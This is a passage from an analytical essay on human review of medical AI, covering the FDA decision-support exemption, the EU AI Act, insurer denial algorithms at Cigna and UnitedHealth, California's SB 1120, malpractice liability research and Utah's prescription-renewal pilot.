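Clinicians miss many of a machine's errors, but lawmakers and regulators still treat clinician review as a safeguard. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. American federal law goes further and exempts some software from regulation because a professional can check it. European law requires makers to design systems that a person can oversee, and California reserves one kind of decision for a licensed clinician.

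### The American exemption for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, sets out the four criteria. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

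1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

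Under the first criterion, software that reads mammograms, retinal photographs or Pap smears is always a device. The exemption mainly covers software that works from medical records, such as a program that recommends an antibiotic. The same program would be a device if it advised patients directly. The professional's ability to check the advice therefore takes the place of FDA review.

The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends and provides. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. Makers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can understand this information. But a program can meet the criterion even if most clinicians never open the explanation. In the commentary *FDA loosens AI oversight*, the physician Lazarus (2026) expects that many will not,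 especially when the recommendation looks reasonable and their employer rewards speed.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's earlier guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), interpreted the third criterion in light of automation bias. The agency argued that clinicians are more likely to accept software's advice uncritically when it gives a single answer instead of a list, and that urgent decisions leave too little time to consider other information. It therefore held that software that gave one specific answer, or supported a time-critical decision, was directing the clinician's judgement rather than supporting it, and remained a device.

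Industry lawyers objected. The law firm Sidley (2022) argued that Congress could not have meant automation bias to disqualify software, since all decision support involves automation. It also warned that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one answer is by far the most probable. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics included the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee.

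The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another on 29 January. The table compares the 2022 text with the later one.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
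| Software for time-critical decisions | Fails the third criterion | Fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for review |
| Definition of automation bias | Under the third criterion | Under the fourth criterion, in the same words |
| Statement that urgency increases automation bias | Included | Included |
| Warning that users are more likely to accept a single answer | Included | Deleted |

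Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt, so moving automation bias and time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth does not exempt anything by itself, although JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes their removal from the third as widening the exemption. For example, the FDA says a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can escape enforcement, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is still a device.

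The main change permits single recommendations, which the deleted warning would have contradicted. Lazarus sees a good case for the change, because developers had been padding their output with options that no sensible doctor would choose. The experiments on automation bias do not settle whether the padding protected anybody, because they showed that radiologists often followed a single wrong rating but did not include a comparison group that received a list.

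Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the FDA for still supporting its concern about automation bias with only one source, a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but later experiments with doctors found the same bias. The evidence on urgency is weaker, since time pressure only slightly changed how much the pathology experts relied on the AI.

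A bigger weakness, as the National Law Review points out, is that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. The maker decides first, has a commercial reason to conclude that only one is, and does not have to show the software to the FDA before selling it.

Hospitals may also lose information they could use to check such software themselves. A rule finalised in late 2023 requires developers of certified health-record systems to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its training data, outside testing and maintenance schedule. In January 2026 the US health department proposed dropping this requirement, saying there was little evidence that the disclosures had been useful in care. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, argues that the disclosures were mainly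 for hospital purchasing and quality committees, and that without them each hospital would have to investigate every product itself.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article itself uses. A medical device that uses AI generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to certify it under EU device law. That would include ChestLink and DERM, which are in the two highest risk classes.

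Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. A hospital could probably let ChestLink report normal X-rays on its own, as long as trained staff monitored it and could switch it off. The American exemption, by contrast, assumes that a person reviews each output.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. Training did not stop the Pakistani doctors from following planted errors, although warnings and encouragement to verify helped people in flight simulators. A doctor who has thirty seconds per case cannot do much to counter automation bias, even if they know about it.

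No medical device has had to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, EU lawmakers separated this proposal from a larger package and hurried it through before the first deadline, in August 2026. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the new dates:

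| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities.

A second reform could matter more for medicine. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the list of product laws that connects devices to the AI Act. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a September press release, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned that this change could remove medical devices from the AI Act. Its members are paid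 to test products, so they have an interest in keeping the rules. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

California's law concerns health insurers, which can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna had been meeting this requirement.

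Cigna's system, called PXDX, compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former employee told the reporters. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

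At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. For another kind of review, the advance approval of expensive treatment, Cigna's internal targets allowed about four minutes per case. In the reporters' later article, which the physicians' group PNHP reposted, medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. Spending four minutes on each PXDX denial would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

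Cigna's savings depended on the reviews being nominal. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to review it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A real review at the usual cost would have used up the whole saving.

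This happened even though nobody had shown that PXDX was reliable. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. One case cannot establish an error rate, and appeals would not reveal it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. According to a congressional letter reported by ProPublica, about 80% of certain Cigna refusals of advance approval were overturned when challenged. But advance approval is a different process, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

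Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not keep anyone from getting care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The judge has not ruled on whether Cigna broke the law. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated their claims. Such cases are hard to bring because patients rarely know whether software contributed to a denial.

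### UnitedHealth: a target of 1%

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is more about the reviewers' authority than their speed. The software estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment. In a statement quoted by Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the company said the tool only helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

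InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers gave staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff could hardly depart from the projection, and if it applied to the average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening others. Either way, even a reviewer with plenty of time and a complete file would have had little freedom to disagree.

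The remaining claims in the lawsuit are that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI review board did (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the subsidiary that runs it. The subsidiary's other policies might have contributed to that rise, as well as the software. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about how to calculate damages,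 and the court had not decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### California's SB 1120

California's legislature passed SB 1120 in August 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1120* (2024), cites the nH Predict lawsuit as background. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. Insurers' associations opposed it unless lawmakers removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval.

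The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. The reviewer must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect it.

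The law's restriction applies only to decisions that go against the patient, so software can still approve a claim without a clinician. This makes sense if wrongly refusing care is worse than wrongly paying for it, and it also limits the cost of review.

But SB 1120's central requirement was already law. The committee acknowledged in its analysis that only a qualified clinician could deny care as medically unnecessary. California also required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly, and a former state insurance commissioner told ProPublica that it was hard to see how a review lasting seconds could comply. SB 1120 makes it clearer that a doctor who signs a denial without considering the patient's history breaks the law. It generally requires insurers to decide within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but sets no minimum review time.

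State law may not help patients like those in the Minnesota lawsuit. Their plans were part of Medicare, and the judge found that federal law overrode several of their state-law claims.

### Price's objection, and the clinician who knows the patient

Nicholson Price, a University of Michigan law professor who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argues that rules that require human review give clinicians a job they cannot do. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he divides the governance of medical AI into central work by bodies such as the FDA, local work by hospitals, and whatever remains for the individual clinician. Much remains for clinicians, and he points to growing evidence that they are poorly prepared for it.

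The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an example from Price's article. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray and one result could not have discovered this, because doing so required comparing results across hospitals. Small hospitals often lack the staff for such tests, so the work falls to clinicians who are already short of time.

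The FDA's guidance on the fourth criterion illustrates Price's objection. The agency wants software makers to describe their data so that clinicians can assess whether it represents their own patients and whether the developers followed good practice, such as testing on data they had not used for training. A doctor choosing an antibiotic between appointments is unlikely to answer these questions well, because they require a statistician's skills and access to the data.

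The usual argument for human review is that only the clinician knows the patient. Josh Becker, the state senator who introduced SB 1120, said that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs", according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California's “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. Price describes the human in the loop more cautiously, as someone who "presumably knows the patient".

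The reply is persuasive for a treating doctor, who may know that a patient refuses transfusions or cannot afford a drug. It is much less persuasive for an insurer's medical director, who knows the patient only from the file. Van Terheyden's complaint about Cigna was that somebody "with no knowledge of me" had second-guessed a clinical decision. SB 1120 addresses this by requiring the reviewer to consider the treating clinician's recommendation, which is a sensible substitute for knowing the patient if the reviewer reads it.

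Knowing a patient also does not help a doctor judge whether an algorithm works. Price's short-term proposal accounts for both points by having regulators and hospitals give clinicians who stay in the loop defined, limited roles, with training and support. A doctor could check that the software has the right facts about the patient, while the hospital or the FDA tests its accuracy. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to test how AI performs with minimal clinical oversight, so that clinics without specialists can use it safely, and experts to audit random samples afterwards instead of reviewing every case. That would require new routes to authorise autonomous systems.

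### How a regulator could detect nominal review

A reviewer who never finds an error could satisfy all three laws on paper, so regulators need some way to measure what reviewers do. The simplest evidence is time per case and whether the reviewer opened the patient's record. Insurers may already have this information. Cigna, for example, sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. Regulators could use such records to prove that a review was nominal, as when it took 1.2 seconds, but not that it was real, because a reviewer who has to spend four minutes on each case can open the file and wait.

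The override rate is also ambiguous, because a doctor who never rejects the software's output may be careless or may be using very good software. A minimum override rate would encourage doctors to reject correct outputs, much as some laboratories treated the federal ceiling on Pap smear workloads as a target.

A better measure is whether reviewers override the machine more often when it is wrong. With *d* and *f* again standing for the shares of errors caught and of correct outputs wrongly overridden, a regulator could calculate

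*d* − *f*

A reviewer's score is the percentage of errors they catch minus the percentage of correct outputs they wrongly override. A doctor who signs everything scores zero, and so does one who rejects 5% of cases at random. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs scores 79 percentage points. A high score shows that the reviewer is distinguishing errors from correct outputs, but the review may still do more harm than good if the machine hardly ever errs.

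Seeded errors would let a regulator estimate *d*, the detection rate. For an insurer, these would be claims that the software marked for denial but independent doctors agreed were payable. About 60 cases would be enough to estimate an 80% detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points. The test cases would have to look like real ones, and no patient's payment should depend on them.

A regulator could also have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of real denials. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points, even for an insurer that issues 300,000. The sample has to include denials that nobody appealed. If only 5% of Cigna's patients appealed, as the company expected, nobody would re-examine 285,000 of those 300,000 denials.

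Regulators could also ask what happens to reviewers who disagree with the machine. A target like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth would show up in performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records, not in records of time spent or files opened. The Minnesota plaintiffs needed a court order to get some of those personnel records. California's regulators already have to check compliance with SB 1120 during their periodic inspections of health plans, so they could request the same documents without a lawsuit.

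## Liability: who pays when the clinician signs off

An inspection can expose an insurer whose doctors sign off on whatever the software proposes, but it does not compensate a patient injured by a wrong decision. The patient has to bring a claim, and their chances against the clinician, the hospital or the software's maker depend heavily on whether a clinician approved the software's output.

### Two routes to compensation

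A patient who sues a clinician for malpractice must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury. In the United States, the standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the same resources, so a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. Hospitals usually have to pay for the negligence of their employees, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, which makes it harder to hold the hospital responsible.

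A patient who sues the maker under product liability law generally has to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture of a particular item or the warnings. Proving a defect in software is often harder than proving malpractice. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that most American states expect the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. That is difficult for somebody who cannot see how an AI system produced its output. Courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product, because it is not tangible.

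FDA approval can also block a claim. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the agency's strictest review. Most medical AI reaches the market through a lighter review that gives makers much less protection. But AutoPap had premarket approval, so under the 2008 ruling, a woman whose slide it wrongly cleared might have had no human reader to sue and little chance of winning a claim against the maker.

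### How a reviewer moves the blame

American courts developed the learned intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs. A drug company normally meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. The doctor must then inform the patient, and may be liable for malpractice if they don't. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) applies this doctrine to AI. If software advises a doctor, its developer may have the same protection as a drug company. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no intermediary and the developer loses that protection. The doctrine covers only failures to warn, so it does not protect a developer from a claim that the software was badly designed.

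The doctrine also assumes that the doctor can judge the product's risks. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 article on misdiagnosis by generative AI, argues that doctors often can't do this with language models. When a model invents convincing evidence for its answer, a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect the failure.

Contracts can have a similar effect. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a 2023 case that Mello and Guha describe, heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal. The physicians followed its output, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence left final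 decisions to the physicians. The law firm Hogan Lovells cites this ruling in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, where it suggests that AI companies' marketing and training materials should describe AI as an addition to independent medical judgement, never a replacement for it.

*Sampson* is only one case, and courts have sometimes let negligence claims against developers proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

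Few relevant cases exist. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and analyzed 51 decisions on physical injuries involving software, some of them outside healthcare. Even fewer concerned AI specifically, and the courts did not clearly distinguish it from other software. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems* (2025) examines 31 legal cases and reported harms from AI in healthcare, but these also involve health insurers, state health departments and care facilities. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has only recently received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. Predictions about the liability of doctors who use AI therefore rely mostly on general legal principles and experiments.

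### Follow or override: the four combinations

In JAMA in 2019, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied those principles to a doctor advised by AI. The doctor must choose between a standard treatment and an unusual one, and the wrong choice will harm the patient. The AI recommends one of them, correctly or not, and the doctor either follows or overrides the advice. The table shows whether the doctor would probably be liable in each case.

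| AI's advice | Doctor | Patient | Liable now, if AI recommended standard care? | Liable now, if AI recommended unusual care? | Liable if following AI becomes the standard of care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Unharmed | No | No | No |
| Right | Overrides | Harmed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Follows | Harmed | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Overrides | Unharmed | No | No | No |

Under present law, the doctor's safest choice is to give standard care whatever the AI recommends. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price, Gerke and Cohen's conclusion that doctors are safest using AI as a "confirmatory tool". If they do this, patients lose much of the benefit of an AI that outperforms doctors, because that benefit comes from the cases where its recommendation differs from standard care.

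If following AI became the standard of care, the legally safest choice for doctors would be to follow it every time. A doctor who wrongly overrode the AI could lose a lawsuit, while one who correctly overrode it would be no better off legally than a doctor who followed good advice, since neither would have an injured patient.

The change would probably happen in stages. Price and his co-authors, quoted by HealthExec, expected that doctors would be able to cite the AI's advice in their defence well before courts penalised them for rejecting it. American law also tends to protect doctors who follow the practice of a respectable minority of their profession. For a time, doctors could therefore defend either following the AI or overriding it.

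Legal scholars disagree about whether malpractice law will come to require doctors to use AI. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that it will in some areas, once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis. They feared that doctors would then lose the skill to correct the machines. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, disagrees where English law applies. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what the defendant did, and whether that practice has a logical basis. Berz argues that a machine's better average accuracy does not by itself make it unreasonable to disagree with it about a particular patient. In Berz's view, a duty to rely on AI would arise only if health institutions had endorsed the system and doctors had enough information to judge its output.

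Who pays will depend partly on what doctors come to regard as normal. Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons (Medical Economics, 2025). The surgeons did not consider AI part of the standard of care, but many expected it to become so. They generally accepted that final responsibility remained theirs.

### How mock jurors judge an override

American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, so researchers have tested how the public judges doctors who accept or reject AI advice. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher, and the doctor accepted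 or rejected the advice. In every story, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. A higher score in the table means a lower risk of liability.

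| Doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed AI, gave standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed AI, gave unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected AI, gave standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected AI, gave unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first American survey, following the AI's advice raised the score by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. The AI's support therefore affected the score more than medical custom did, although Price and his co-authors had expected custom to be decisive. In the second survey, the two effects shrank to 0.42 and 0.29 points. The surveys worded the question somewhat differently, so public opinion may not have changed as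 much as these effects did.

All four groups gave their lowest score to the doctor who was advised to give standard care but rejected the advice. But a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose did not clearly score better than one who followed the unusual advice. Standard care therefore protected doctors less than the legal analysis suggests.

Hindsight may explain part of this pattern. The patient was harmed in every case, so every doctor who rejected the AI's advice had rejected good advice. Participants may have objected to the mistake rather than to disagreeing with a machine. Real jurors would have the same bias, because they wouldn't see cases where a doctor correctly overrode the AI and there was no injured patient to sue.

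Michael Bernstein of Brown University led a similar study of radiologists, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 participants considered two cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality, one of them bleeding in the brain. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. In the brain case, the results were:

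| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |
| AI also missed the bleeding, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |

The AI's disagreement clearly hurt the radiologist. Its agreement may have helped slightly, but the fall from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance.

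A simple model shows how this could change a radiologist's decisions. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a probability *q* of bleeding and would lose a lawsuit over a missed bleed with probability *v*. If they order another test whenever *q·v* exceeds some fixed cost *c*, they will order it when

*q* > *c* / *v*

Raising *v* from 56% to 75% lowers this threshold by about a quarter. A radiologist who would have ordered the test at a 4% suspicion of bleeding would order it at 3% if AI had flagged the scan. That would catch some more bleeds but also add unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes the pressure in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

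The same group found that an extra reading offered some legal protection. In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, nearly 75% said the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the alert. The diagnosis and the harm were the same in both cases. Hospitals could therefore adopt a second reading for legal protection without knowing whether it catches more errors. In the earlier trial of AI-assisted diagnosis by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who formed their own opinion first did no better overall.

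These participants read short summaries and heard no competing expert witnesses. Most real malpractice claims also settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

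One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank. The operators inferred from misleading readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage attributed the accident to human error. Elish argues that this explanation obscured the poor control-room design and the role of managers who had skimped on maintenance, though she does not deny that the operators made the accident worse.

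*Sampson* is a fairly good example of liability falling on clinicians rather than developers. The physicians faced trial, while the developer escaped a negligence claim based on the same wrong output. Etkin and Joralemon warn that clinicians may even become liable for failing to ask patients about advice from a chatbot that the clinicians never used.

The experiments support a narrower version of Elish's claim. Mock jurors were fairly lenient towards doctors who followed bad advice, and harsher towards those who wrongly rejected good advice, much as the operators at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic system that was working correctly. But participants were not asked to divide blame between the doctor and the software's maker, so the experiments cannot show whether the doctor took blame that belonged to the maker. The radiologist in the brain case also had more control than Elish's operators,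 with access to the scan and the authority to diagnose the bleeding.

The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth are evidence against the idea that blame falls on the nearest human. Company doctors signed Cigna's denials, but patients sued the company, which had designed the process and could afford to pay. Even when an employer or insurer pays the patient, the doctor's reputation may suffer. Doctors also remain answerable to state licensing boards, as a lawyer points out in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026).

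### New rules in Europe and proposals in America

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold makers responsible. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for their financial losses.

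Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The maker owes the patient the same amount even if someone else, such as a careless doctor, contributed to the injury, but it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor under national law.

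This weakens the maker's incentive to keep a clinician in the loop as protection against liability, but does not remove it. A maker could argue that software that misses some cancers is not defective if the instructions tell a doctor to check every result. The patient could reply that the maker should have foreseen automation bias, because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 article on medical responsibility, stresses that much depends on national implementation and that courts must assess product defects and professional negligence separately.

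The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over reviving such rules. Berz notes that the proposal treated cases where a clinician acted on AI advice as ordinary negligence. If lawmakers revived it unchanged, it might do little for patients whose doctors had signed off on that advice.

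In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for US laws to protect physicians from liability when they use AI as intended and it injures a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. The proposal goes further than the association's 2019 policy, which concerned autonomous systems. Its effect on review would depend on what "as intended" means. Doctors would keep a legal reason to check a decision support tool's output if the intended use includes checking, but would lose it if opening the tool and accepting its answer were enough.

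Malpractice insurers have little basis for predicting how courts will divide these costs. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, calls the law "unsettled" in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial*. Meanwhile, hospitals and developers can divide the costs by contract. Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals make developers pay for errors in the software's output, accept responsibility for misuse themselves, and require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance. They think hospitals can get these terms because many developers compete for their business. The licence in *Sampson* instead left responsibility with the clinic.

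### Preserving review, hollowing it out or ending it

Liability can keep human review in place even when review harms patients. The better machine from the earlier arithmetic is expected to make 0.5 errors in 1,000 cases. Adding a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs raises the expected total to 10.3. If the maker pays for the machine's uncaught errors and the clinician pays for wrongful overrides, the maker pays for 0.3 errors instead of 0.5. The maker therefore saves money by keeping a reviewer who makes patients much worse off. With a licence like HeartWise's, it might avoid paying even for the 0.3.

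The clinician can reduce the risk by never overriding the AI. This eliminates the 10 added errors, and the clinician can defend the remaining 0.5 by pointing out that the AI recommended the same thing. The AI's maker still has someone to share the blame. Both therefore have reasons to accept nominal review. Patients get the same decisions an autonomous device would make, but they pay for a reviewer and may find it harder to establish who is responsible.

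Better records could make this defence less attractive by making it riskier to sign without looking. The opinion article that Sánchez cites recommends that clinicians record a reason for accepting or rejecting AI's advice, other than that the AI gave it. Berz argues that English courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose relevant information it controls. However, clinicians with thirty seconds per case might paste in a standard explanation.

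Liability can also help to end human review. If courts began to treat overriding a superior machine as negligence, hospitals would have little reason to pay for a reviewer who could not disagree with it without legal risk. If a maker accepts liability itself, as IDx did for its eye-screening system, a clinician no longer needs to take the blame. Doctronic, which runs Utah's prescription-renewal system, has likewise taken out malpractice insurance for its AI.

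A maker that removes the clinician loses some legal protection. In May 2025 a federal court held that a chatbot can count as a product in a design-defect claim, in a case against Character Technologies that later settled. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports a 2026 lawsuit that also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Companies that cannot afford insurance against such claims may keep clinician review even when their software no longer needs it.

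## Utah's prescription pilot: physician review reduced in stages

In January 2026, Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant, began using AI for a routine medical task in a Utah pilot: renewing prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. At first, a physician approves every renewal. If the results satisfy the state, physicians will check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and later only a sample. Doctronic insured the AI against malpractice claims because it wants the AI to renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one.

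### A promise not to enforce the law

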